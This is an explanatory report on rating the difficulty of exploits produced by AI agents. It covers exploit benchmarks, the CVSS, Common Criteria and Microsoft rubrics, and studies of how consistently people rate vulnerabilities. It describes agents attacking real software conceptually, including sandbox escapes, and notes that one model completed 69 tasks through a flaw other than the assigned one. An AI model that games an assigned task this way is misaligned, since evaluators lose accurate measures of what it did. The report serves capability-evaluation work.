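# Grading the difficulty of exploits produced by AI agents

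## What it means to say that an exploit was difficult

A vulnerability is a defect in software or hardware that could let someone break its security rules. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve a security effect, such as reading a protected file or running unauthorised code on another person's machine. Specialists have developed exploits for decades, and AI agents (language models that run commands, look at the results and try again) now do so too. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 vulnerabilities from real software, with two hours for each. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, wrote working exploits for 157 of them.

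How impressive an AI agent's exploits are depends on how hard they were to write. Difficulty here means the skill, time and other resources needed to complete a stated exploitation task under stated conditions. Security practitioners have an established numerical scale for how serious a vulnerability is but no equally established one for how difficult it is to exploit, so accounts of what AI agents have done tend to rely on descriptions, such as that the target was famous or that the bug had gone unnoticed for years.

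### From a flaw to control

The first sign that a vulnerability is real is often a proof of concept, an input that triggers it. Often the input only crashes the program, but the term can also cover more. In its guide to deciding which flaws to fix first, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) includes ready-made attack code from public collections in "public PoC", and such code is much closer to a finished exploit than a crash is.

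*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes the route from crash to exploit as a ladder. Its target is V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. An input first has to reach the flawed lines of code, and then it has to make the program misbehave there. Next the exploit developer turns the misbehaviour into a controllable, repeatable ability, called a primitive, such as reading or changing a chosen piece of memory. V8 confines the first primitives to a walled-off region of memory, so the developer has to escape that region before taking the last step, which is to control what instructions the processor runs. An attacker who only wants to read secrets can stop well before that step. The eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested in the spring of 2026 routinely reached the flawed code and triggered crashes, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 escaped the walled-off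 region, and it did so on a single bug.

Defenders add mitigations, which make vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. Address randomisation puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit cannot rely on knowing where anything is. A stack canary is a secret value placed where a common kind of overflow would overwrite it, so a change to the value reveals the overflow. A sandbox, such as the one inside V8, confines a program so that taking it over does not give control of the whole system. An attacker who succeeds inside a sandbox often needs a second vulnerability to get out.

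The difficulty of an exploit also depends on whether the flaw was already known. A zero-day is a vulnerability not yet known to the software's maker, and an N-day is one that someone has already disclosed or patched. The patch for an N-day shows where the faulty lines are, so anyone exploiting it can skip most of the search. Producing a zero-day exploit requires finding the flaw as well, so calling one "difficult" may mean that the flaw was hard to find, hard to exploit, or both.

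### Severity, likelihood, difficulty and harm

People mix up four quantities when they talk about dangerous vulnerabilities. The most familiar is severity, which usually combines ease of attack with possible harm. Its standard measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a score from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says that CVSS measures severity and not risk. CVSS doesn't measure difficulty either, even though ease of attack affects the score. When a software maker announces a vulnerability without giving any details, NVD assumes the worst and assigns a 10. That rule is sensible for deciding what to patch, but the score is worthless as a measure of how hard the exploit would be to write, because nobody yet knows what the flaw is.

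Likelihood is the chance that attackers will use the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that exploitation will be observed within the next 30 days, and its estimates can differ greatly from severity scores. *Assessing vulnerability risks with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2023), an article from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a scan of a deliberately insecure practice application in which one flaw has a severity of 9.8 but a 0.08% chance of exploitation in the coming month. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study that put the share of flaws with observed exploitation at 5%.

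The other 95% are not necessarily hard to exploit, because attackers go where the gain is. A trivial flaw in a program that nobody runs may never be exploited, while a very hard one in a popular phone may be worth months of work. CISA's guide sorts vulnerabilities into those with no evidence of exploitation, those with a public proof of concept and those under active exploitation, but it warns that this status does not measure how easily an adversary could develop an exploit. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, also publishes this classification.

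The harm an exploit does to the world is also separate from its difficulty. CISA rates the control an attacker gains over the software separately from the wider damage, which ranges from bankruptcies to deaths. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that was made public in 2014, shows that a simple exploit can cause widespread harm. According to NIST's *BF Tool APP Tutorial*, each use of it could expose up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory, including private keys and login details. The security firm Cromulence calls it a straightforward memory disclosure, and notes that it cast doubt on the security of more than 60% of encrypted internet traffic. Besides patching, site owners had to revoke and reissue keys and certificates, and users had to change their passwords.

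### Difficulty belongs to a task

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* does not give the Heartbleed vulnerability a difficulty score on its own. Irregular is a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, and SOLVE is its system for scoring the difficulty of security challenges. To score a challenge based on Heartbleed, one would have to know what information the solver starts with, whether the task is to look for bugs anywhere in OpenSSL or to attack a particular server that uses it, and whether the objective is to leak data, run code or gain higher privileges.

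A rating becomes possible once somebody settles those points. Irregular's example is a puzzle from the 2014 Plaid CTF, a capture-the-flag competition in which teams solve security challenges by retrieving a hidden string that only a successful attack reveals. The organisers set up an old web server with the Heartbleed flaw and loaded the string into its memory, and the solver had to read it out. Someone handed the OpenSSL source code in 2013 and asked whether anything was wrong with it would have faced a very different task, even though the flaw is the same.

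A rater also has to know a challenge's solution before scoring it. Irregular will not score a challenge that requires finding a zero-day the rater doesn't know, because the rating depends on what the vulnerability turns out to be.

Several conditions can make the same vulnerability easier or harder to exploit:

- Access to source code. A solver without it has to work from the compiled program or from the outside. Quantity counts as well: Irregular treats a flaw buried in 50,000 lines as harder than the same kind of flaw in a 50-line puzzle.
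- Hints, which range from a sentence of description to the official patch. Wang and colleagues withhold the patch by default. Lee and Brumley provide it.
- An existing crash. Here the two benchmarks are the other way round, since Wang and colleagues start the agent off with an input that triggers the flaw and Lee and Brumley leave the agent to produce one.
- Active mitigations. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turned a minor-looking V8 bug into full code execution while several of the browser's normal defences were off. With the defences back on, it failed.
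- Starting access. A flawed service may run with full administrator rights, in which case taking it over is the end of the job, or under a weak account, in which case a second attack has to follow. Some flaws are open only to an attacker who is already inside the network.
- Time and number of attempts. Given six hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well past the second hour.
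- Help along the way, from a person or from an automated coach. Lee and Brumley run coached attempts as a separate condition, and found that coaching helped some models and hurt others.

The objective also needs to be defined carefully. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in 226 of Wang and colleagues' tasks, but in 69 of those it used a flaw other than the assigned one, so its official total is 157. Both numbers are correct, but the first counts successes by any route and the second counts only those through the assigned flaw. The unassigned route was often easier.

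Comparing results across benchmarks without accounting for these conditions can lead to absurd conclusions. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 V8 bugs (44%) in Lee and Brumley's set with every standard defence switched on, but on only 38 of the 185 V8 bugs (about 21%) in Wang and colleagues' set with the defences off. It is more likely that the gap arose because the tasks differ in nearly every other way than because defences help the attacker. The sets contain different bugs, and some of Wang and colleagues' may not be exploitable at all. The agents also had different starting points (a patch or a crash) and different limits (two hours or 300 turns, each turn being one round of thinking plus one action).

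### Judgement and experiment

Much of the current demand for difficulty ratings comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the early case for these evaluations, arguing that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking, to make responsible decisions about training and release. A list of solved puzzles helps little with those decisions. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that an impressive skill is not automatically dangerous, but becomes so when it weakens something that had been holding a particular actor back. It pictures the threshold of a harmful outcome as a gate, whose height represents how hard the outcome is for that actor to reach, not how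 severe it would be.

An evaluator needs to know how hard the test tasks were. Irregular distinguishes two ways of finding out. One is judgement, in which somebody who understands the challenge decides how hard it is. NYU CTF Bench, a set of competition puzzles for testing AI models, uses the points that each puzzle's author assigned, from 1 to 500. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its difficulty levels by the experience a task typically requires, from less than one year for an apprentice-level task to more than ten for an expert one. Judgement takes fairly little effort and works on a challenge that nobody has attempted yet, but different people may rate the same challenge differently. SOLVE tries to reduce this disagreement by using a formula to calculate difficulty from the rater's answers to fixed questions. Irregular concedes that experts may still disagree, and that in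 practice raters often compare one challenge with another.

The other way is to let people try and see how they do. Cybench, another set of puzzles for AI models, rates each puzzle by its first-solve time, the time from its release in a competition until the first team solves it. This time is an observed fact, but it reflects more than the puzzle's difficulty. Teams choose which puzzle to open first, and may leave a hard one until morning in their own time zone. Part of the recorded time may be spent waiting for a computer to finish a long calculation. Competitions also draw teams of different strength, so Irregular argues that four hours in one is not equivalent to four hours in another. Rating a new puzzle this way requires a new competition, which is expensive.

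One could run the experiment on AI models instead of people, and benchmarks do this whenever they report a success rate. But a rating based only on what current models solve could not be independent evidence of those models' capabilities. More fundamentally, Irregular wants a score that depends only on the challenge, but admits that it is unclear, even in theory, whether a task that is hard for people is also hard for a model. If difficulty differs between people and models, graders will have to state which solver each score applies to.

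### What a usable scale has to do

Irregular would like to be able to report, for example, that an AI consistently solves challenges of level 3, struggles at level 5 and cannot solve level 7. Such a statement is meaningful only if the levels put tasks in order, so that a solver who can handle level 7 can generally handle level 5. Wang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that tasks can be ordered this way. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ordinary programs, by 107 exploits to 71, but lost to it on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by 12 to 22. Each model also solved dozens of tasks that the other missed. Some of that is surely luck, because each model had one attempt per task, but a single scale of difficulty cannot represent two solvers with different strengths.

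Independent raters also have to assign roughly the same level to the same task more often than they would by chance. This inter-rater agreement is not enough by itself, because raters who have learned the same rubric could agree perfectly on a level that is unrelated to who succeeds. The level therefore also has to predict which solvers are likely to complete a task that nobody has tried.

Agreement matters most when a decision depends on the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends that evaluators fix a capability threshold before testing begins and that experts be able to agree on whether a model has passed it. This threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Even a well-chosen threshold can become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that capabilities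 considered advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice. A task that needed an expert in 2014 may need only a public tool now, so a difficulty rating should include a date.

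## The rubrics security practitioners use

A rubric is a fixed set of questions with a rule for turning the answers into a rating. Three rubrics for vulnerabilities and attacks are widely used: CVSS, the attack-potential points of the Common Criteria certification standard, and Microsoft's Exploitability Index. Their makers designed them to help people decide what to patch or which products to certify, not to grade the person or program that writes an exploit, but all three deal with ease of attack in some way.

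### The exploitability formula in CVSS 3.1

A rater using CVSS chooses a value for each of several metrics, and a formula converts the choices into a severity score. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, sets out four metrics for how an attacker can exploit a flaw. Each value has a weight, and a higher weight raises the score.

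| Metric | What the rater judges | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |

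The exploitability part of the score is a product:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

It can range from about 0.1 to 3.9. The rater also judges how far the attacker could read data (confidentiality), alter it (integrity) or block access to it (availability). A high loss has a weight of 0.56, a low loss 0.22 and no loss 0. These weights give the impact part, which can reach about 5.9:

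Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]

The base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the damage crosses a security boundary, such as a sandbox, slightly different weights and equations apply, and the total cannot exceed 10.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) contains an example that can be scored under both version 3.1 and version 4.0. Someone with an ordinary account on a machine sends the operating system a trivial request and gets back the administrator's password. FIRST rates the attack as Local, with Low complexity, Low privileges, no user interaction, and high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under version 3.1, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83, and impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. Their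 sum rounds up to a score of 7.8. FIRST's own score, under version 4.0, is 8.5.

If the complexity had been High, the version 3.1 score would have been 7.0 instead of 7.8. Both scores fall in the "high" severity band, so the metric closest to difficulty would not have changed the flaw's label.

OSV's *CVE-2022-41741* (2022), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, has exactly the same version 3.1 ratings and the same 7.8. It concerns a flaw in the part of the NGINX web server that handles MP4 video. That flaw corrupts memory, so an attacker who wants more than a crash still has to build an exploit, while the password flaw needs a single request. The scores are equal all the same. (Another rater might well choose High complexity for the NGINX flaw.)

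The scores can tie like this because the weights don't represent amounts of work. FIRST gives network attacks the highest Attack Vector weight because more people are in a position to launch them. A High complexity rating covers several kinds of obstacle. The attacker may have to collect details about the target's configuration, get into the network path between two machines, defeat an advanced mitigation, or repeatedly try to trigger a race condition, a flaw that appears only when two operations happen to coincide. In a footnote, FIRST says that a High rating implies some extra effort but not how much, so an exploit that needs an extra afternoon can get the same rating as one that needs an extra year.

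Finding the flaw doesn't count either. FIRST tells raters to assume the attacker has already found the vulnerability and knows the target's general configuration and default defences.

To set the weights, a group of FIRST's members assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities and sorted the vulnerabilities into four severity levels. The consultancy Deloitte & Touche then helped the group adjust the formula until its scores matched those levels to within half a point. The weights were not based on measurements of attackers at work, so although the weight for Low complexity is 1.75 times the weight for High, a High-complexity exploit does not necessarily take 1.75 times as long to write.

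### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0, released in November 2023, was partly a response to the crowded definition of High complexity. FIRST argued that defeating address randomisation takes much more exploit engineering than repeating an attack until it wins a race, and that version 3.1 had penalised the two equally. The new version splits the old metric in two:

- Attack Complexity now concerns obstacles whose main purpose is security. It is High if the attacker has to get around a mitigation, or has to obtain a secret, such as an encryption key, separately for each target.
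- Attack Requirements concerns conditions that arise from the way the software is installed and run, such as a race condition or the need for a position on the network path.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the version 4.0 specification, distinguishes Attack Complexity from Attack Requirements by what happens if the attacker does nothing about them. The attack always fails if the attacker ignores an Attack Complexity obstacle, but it may occasionally succeed if the attacker ignores an Attack Requirements condition. Attack Complexity also excludes time and number of attempts, so it shows that there is a defence to overcome but not how long overcoming it takes.

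Mitigations built into the product make Attack Complexity High in the base score. An organisation records mitigations it has added itself, such as a custom firewall filter, in a separate set of environmental metrics. Many published scores include only the base metrics, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes such scores as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity".

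The worst-case rule matters when one flaw affects several versions of a product. In an example from FIRST's user guide, a flaw has Low complexity on an old operating system and High complexity on a newer one with better protection. Raters may publish a score for each system, but if they publish only one, it must be the higher score, which is the one for the older system. A reader who sees only that score can't tell how hard the flaw is to exploit on the newer system.

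Version 4.0 also replaced the old formula with a ranking based on expert judgement. A complete set of ratings for a flaw is called a vector, and about 15 million vectors are possible. FIRST sorted them into 270 groups of roughly comparable severity and asked experts to compare the groups. It then ranked the groups with Elo, the system used to rate chess players, counting the group judged more severe as the winner of each comparison. The gap in points between two groups predicts how often an expert would call the higher-ranked one more severe.

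Five of the 30 or more members of the CVSS committee then marked where they thought the ranking should divide into low, medium, high and critical, and FIRST averaged their choices. A clustering algorithm fitted the groups to the scores available within each band. A small adjustment separates vectors inside a group. In one of the user guide's examples, a flaw in the MySQL database scores 5.1 if attackers can reach it from anywhere and 4.9 if the database is on a network closed to the internet. Both vectors fall in the same group, so only the adjustment separates their scores.

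The experts' comparisons produced an order of severity, but the same procedure would work for any quality that experts can compare in pairs, including difficulty. It would not require anyone to decide in advance how many points a bypassed mitigation is worth.

Splitting Attack Complexity changed scores less than its rationale would suggest. When FIRST assigns vectors to groups, it places a flaw at the same lower level whether its complexity is High, it has Attack Requirements, or both. The adjustment within the group doesn't separate these three cases because there is no level below theirs. If all other ratings match, a flaw that requires defeating address randomisation, a flaw that requires winning a race, and a flaw that requires both receive identical scores. Only the vector records the difference, and people often leave it out when they quote a score.

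CVSS also leaves out some of the work when an attack combines several flaws. It rates flaws one at a time, but FIRST offers guidance for rating chains. In its example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effect, and a second gives a local user full control of the machine. The chain's rating takes its exploitability values from the remote flaw and its impact values from the local one. The second exploit therefore raises the attack's rated severity but not its rated complexity, even though someone has to write that exploit too. Attacks on sandboxed programs such as browsers often combine flaws in this way.

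One last metric, Exploit Maturity, changes over time. It lowers the score when nobody has reported attacks or published exploit code, but raters without reliable information must assume that attacks are happening. Published code makes an attack easy for others to repeat, but it isn't evidence that the first exploit was easy to write.

### Attack potential in Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories test the security of products, including smartcards, before certification. The laboratories rate each attack by its "attack potential", which is a measure of what the attack demands of the person carrying it out. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, which adapts the standard's evaluation method to one class of high-security systems, lists five factors:

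- elapsed time
- the attacker's expertise
- knowledge of the target, which runs from public information to closely guarded design details
- the window of opportunity, meaning how freely the attacker can get at the target
- equipment.

The evaluator awards points for each factor and adds them up. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry body for secure devices, compares the general method with the version for smartcards. The smartcard version scores an attack twice, once for identification (working the attack out) and once for exploitation (carrying it out with that knowledge). The ranges for three of the factors are:

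| Factor | General method | Smartcards: identification | Smartcards: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 (under a day) to 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day) to 10 (over four months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

In the general method, the window of opportunity adds between 0 points (unlimited access) and 10 (difficult access), and equipment adds more. If several experts need over six months to break a product, using public information and unlimited access, their attack scores 27 before equipment: 19 for time, 8 for expertise, and 0 for each of the other two factors. If a layman could do the same within a week, the attack would score 1. The evaluator then places the total in a band, which indicates how capable an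 attacker the product can resist.

Scoring an attack once for discovery and again for repetition accounts for something CVSS does not, which is that an attack may take a specialist months to work out and then become easy for everyone. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) gives the example of a script published on the internet. Time is also scored differently in the two phases. Over four months of work earns 6 points if the attacker does it once to discover the attack, but 10 if every repetition takes that long. The final rating is the sum of the two phases, so the separate scores are needed to tell which phase was hard.

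Adding the points can also give very different attacks almost equal totals. A layman who works from public information for more than six months scores 19 points. A team of experts who finish within a week, with critical inside knowledge, scores 1 + 8 + 11 = 20. Both totals assume unlimited access and leave out equipment. A certifier may treat those attacks as similar threats to a product, but somebody grading an AI agent would regard them as different achievements, because the first took patience and the second took skill and privileged information.

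The method has mostly developed around hardware. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, keeps all five factors and adds one for access to samples of the device, since a physical attack may destroy several. With software, an attacker can copy the program and crash it as often as necessary, and a finished exploit may work on every machine that runs it. GlobalPlatform says remote attacks matter much more than physical ones for connected devices, and lists how to carry out "software-only" evaluations among the issues to address. Its experts also say that multi-part attacks are "not really considered", so the method handles chains of exploits poorly, as CVSS does.

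### Microsoft's forecasts

Microsoft once used a rubric called DREAD, which stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Raters scored each threat in these five categories and averaged the scores. Microsoft abandoned DREAD because the ratings were too subjective, and people kept scoring the same threat differently.

The Exploitability Index, which Microsoft (2008) introduced to accompany its security updates, has the narrower purpose of forecasting whether attackers will release working exploit code for each vulnerability that an update fixes. The forecast covered the first 30 days after the security bulletin and originally had three categories: attackers were likely to release code that worked consistently, likely to release code that worked only some of the time, or unlikely to release working code. In the explanation that CGISecurity (2008) reposted,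 Microsoft contrasted the index with the bulletin's severity rating, which assumes that every exploitation attempt succeeds.

Microsoft based its forecasts partly on difficulty, and its vulnerability researchers first reviewed what it would take to exploit each flaw. Microsoft used the top category, "Consistent Exploit Code Likely", when its analysis showed that an attacker could build an exploit that gave the same result every time. The category's definition also included a guess that such a flaw would attract attackers, making an exploit more likely to appear. Microsoft published only the category, so outsiders could not tell whether a flaw was hard to exploit or whether few people would bother with it.

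Mitigations complicated these ratings too. Microsoft gave each flaw a single rating for all supported versions of Windows, and put it in the top category (1) if reliable exploit code was likely on any of them. Microsoft (2011) acknowledged complaints that this took no account of newer defences. Windows 7 had address randomisation and Windows XP did not have it by default, so a flaw could be rated 1 because of XP even though a reliable exploit for Windows 7 would have been much harder to write.

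Microsoft now uses four categories:

| Value | Category | What it tells customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exploitation detected | Microsoft knows of a case of exploitation |
| 1 | Exploitation more likely | A forecast that attackers are more likely to exploit the flaw |
| 2 | Exploitation less likely | A forecast that they are less likely to |
| 3 | Exploitation unlikely | A forecast that they probably won't |

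The index's category names once described the exploit code that attackers could be expected to produce, including how reliable it would be. They now describe exploitation itself, which depends on what attackers choose to do as well as what they can do, so the index has become a less direct measure of difficulty. The category for detected exploitation reports what has already happened and isn't a forecast.

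### Which rubric comes closest

The rubrics differ most clearly in how they respond when an exploitation task becomes harder or easier.

| Change in the task | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | Attack potential | Exploitability Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw takes months to find | No effect | No effect | More points for identification | No effect |
| The exploit has to defeat address randomisation | High complexity, as for a race condition | High complexity, but the same score as for a race condition | More points if it costs time, skill or equipment | May lower the forecast |
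| The work takes over six months instead of under a week | High complexity at most | No effect | 18 more points in the general method | May lower the forecast |
| Somebody publishes a working exploit | Can raise the time-adjusted score | Can raise the time-adjusted score | Fewer points for exploitation | No change if the forecast already allowed for it |

Attack potential comes closest to rating difficulty itself, because it scores the time, expertise, information, access and equipment that an exploitation task requires. It is also the only one of these rubrics that gives points specifically for how long the work takes. A CVSS version 4.0 vector explicitly records whether the attacker has to overcome a mitigation. Attack potential reflects a mitigation only through the extra time, skill or equipment the attacker needs, so two evaluators could agree on a total without agreeing on which defence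 made the attack hard.

Attack potential is also hard to apply to an AI agent, because the points describe a human attacker. If a layman tells an agent to exploit a flaw and the agent succeeds overnight, an evaluator could score the layman's expertise and the hours that passed. That total would be close to zero, and it would describe how easy the attack has become for someone with access to the agent. The evaluator could instead score the expertise and time a human would have needed for the same exploit. That total might be above 20, and it would describe how hard the agent's task was.

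## Whether trained raters give the same score

A CVSS score or an attack-potential total is only as consistent as the raters' answers used to calculate it. Researchers have tested this consistency mostly with CVSS, by asking many people to rate the same vulnerabilities and comparing their ratings. Although CVSS rates severity, its questions about ease of attack require the same kind of judgement as a difficulty rubric would.

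### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same value. It can mislead, because raters who nearly always choose one value will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction, but starts from disagreement:

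α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha also works with missing ratings, ordered scales and more than two raters. In *CTI-HAL*, a 2025 dataset paper on reports about attackers, an alpha of 1 means the raters are unanimous, 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance, and a negative value means they systematically disagree.

Suppose two raters score Attack Complexity as Low or High for two sets of 100 vulnerabilities. In one set, Low and High are equally common, and in the other, nearly all the vulnerabilities are Low.

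| | Balanced set | Mostly Low set |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Low | 45 | 85 |
| Both choose High | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first rater chooses High | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater chooses High | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |

In the mostly Low set, each rater chooses Low 90% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the items. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes such lopsided data as normal in security work, and warns that a low kappa alongside high percentage agreement doesn't necessarily mean the raters did badly.

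None of these statistics shows whether the raters are right.

### The survey of 196 CVSS users

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) studied CVSS version 3.1. After talking to three experts, they ran a preliminary survey in which 18 experienced evaluators each scored ten vulnerabilities. The evaluators' answers differed on many metrics. Eight said it was difficult to score Scope, the metric that records whether the damage crosses a security boundary. Seven had trouble telling Network attacks from Adjacent ones, which require a position on or near the target's network.

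The evaluators also said that Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and the impact metrics depended on details missing from a short description, so Wunder and colleagues concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope in their main survey. That was sensible for a half-hour questionnaire, but it left the study without an agreement figure for Attack Complexity, the CVSS 3.1 metric closest to difficulty.

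The main survey, in the winter of 2020–21, had 196 participants. All were scoring vulnerabilities at the time, and they had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each scored four of eight vulnerabilities. The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random choices would produce. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and a value near 0 means agreement no better than random.

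| Metric | Flaw | Approximate split | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Malicious PDF opened in Chrome | 70% Network, 30% Local | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector | Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 |
| Attack Vector | Interception of a banking app's traffic | 60% Network, 30% Adjacent | 0.75 |
| User Interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | 76% Required | 0.25 |
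| User Interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | 58% Required | 0.02 |
| Scope | Five different flaws | 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The raters were about as divided over the banking app as they were over Chrome, even though the app's 0.75 is much higher than the other results. Finn's coefficient treats the values of Attack Vector as equal steps on a scale, so confusing Network with Adjacent, the next value, counts as a smaller disagreement than confusing Network with Local.

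In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets malicious code to run in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to follow a crafted link, and most participants recognised this as user interaction. In the stored kind, the code is already on the page and runs for anyone who visits. FIRST's worked examples count the visit as user interaction, but many participants didn't.

Scope was worse, because participants split in nearly the same way whatever the flaw was. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The reference answer was Unchanged for three of the five flaws and Changed for the two cross-site scripting flaws, which the majority got wrong.

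Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed with two they hadn't seen. Of these participants, 68% put at least one repeated flaw in a different severity band from before. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. If each rating independently had a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one. The inconsistency therefore seems to have been spread across the participants, not concentrated in a few careless ones.

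### What explained the differences

Wunder and colleagues also checked participants' answers against reference values and looked for personal characteristics that predicted correct ratings. They detected no effect from years of using CVSS, self-rated knowledge of its documentation, or FIRST's training courses, although only 11 people had taken the course for version 3.1.

Participants who consulted the official documentation while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% had never read it. The strongest predictor of accuracy was the number of correct answers to seven test questions about the rules. One question asked what the Availability metric covers. Under FIRST's rules, it covers the performance and operation of the affected component, but 112 of the 196 participants thought it also covered access to data, and 74 answered correctly. Together, all the factors explained only about 12%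 of the variation in accuracy.

Some raters may also have decided on a score first and then chosen answers that produced it. Two of the eight flaws were minor weaknesses that help an attacker but do no damage by themselves, and one participant reported choosing Physical as the attack vector just to get a Low score. A rubric can't make ratings consistent if raters work this way.

Published scores may be more consistent than the survey suggests. Over half the participants said coworkers always or often reviewed their scores, and evaluators at work usually know more about a flaw than they could learn from one paragraph.

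### Students, professionals and the answer key

*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) tested how accurately people score vulnerabilities with CVSS version 3, including its Attack Complexity metric. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students specialising in security, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None had scored vulnerabilities with CVSS version 3 before. After an introductory seminar, each had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from short public descriptions. An answer counted as correct if it matched that of the CVSS committee at FIRST.

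An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), gives the errors for each metric. For the two metrics with only two possible values, they are simply the shares of wrong answers:

| Metric | Students without security training | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | 47% | 35% | 35% |
| User Interaction | 45% | 45% | 28% |

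The untrained students did little better than chance on Attack Complexity. Security knowledge helped, but professional experience made no measurable further difference on that metric. Participants tended to underestimate complexity, so they missed obstacles that the committee had noticed.

The type of experience professionals had mattered more than its length. Among the 13 who filled in a background questionnaire, those who knew more about attack techniques had less than half the odds of getting Attack Complexity wrong, while years in the job had no clear effect on those odds. The group is small, but the result is plausible because someone who has spent years auditing policies may never have built an exploit.

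Participants were as likely to make an error on this metric when they felt sure of their assessment as when they did not. One student who reported being confident got all seven metrics wrong for a flaw in a Windows fax program.

In this experiment, a score is correct if it matches the committee's, but the committee's members don't always agree. Allodi and colleagues left out Scope because its own designers had difficulty identifying the right value. An earlier survey, by Holm and Afridi in 2015, used the National Vulnerability Database as its reference. Wunder and colleagues report that 38% of the ratings from the survey's 384 participants differed in severity from the database's. The database could be wrong in some of those cases, and several of Wunder's participants complained that its scores don't strictly follow the guidelines.

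FIRST can resolve disputes about severity by ruling on its own definitions, but no ruling could determine how hard an exploit is to write.

### Version 4.0 and language models as raters

In version 4.0, FIRST changed two of the metrics that had caused trouble by removing Scope and dividing required user interaction into passive and active kinds. It is still unclear whether raters now agree more. FAU, the German university where Wunder and several of the co-authors worked, launched the *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024), but its results do not appear to have been published.

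In a smaller test reported in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight people from universities and industry rated threats to the protocol. After practising on two examples, they filled in the 11 base metrics of CVSS version 4.0 and ten further factors about AI agents. The researchers calculated a severity band from each set of answers. Pairs of raters got the same band 92% of the time, which is encouraging, but the figure isn't corrected for chance agreement.

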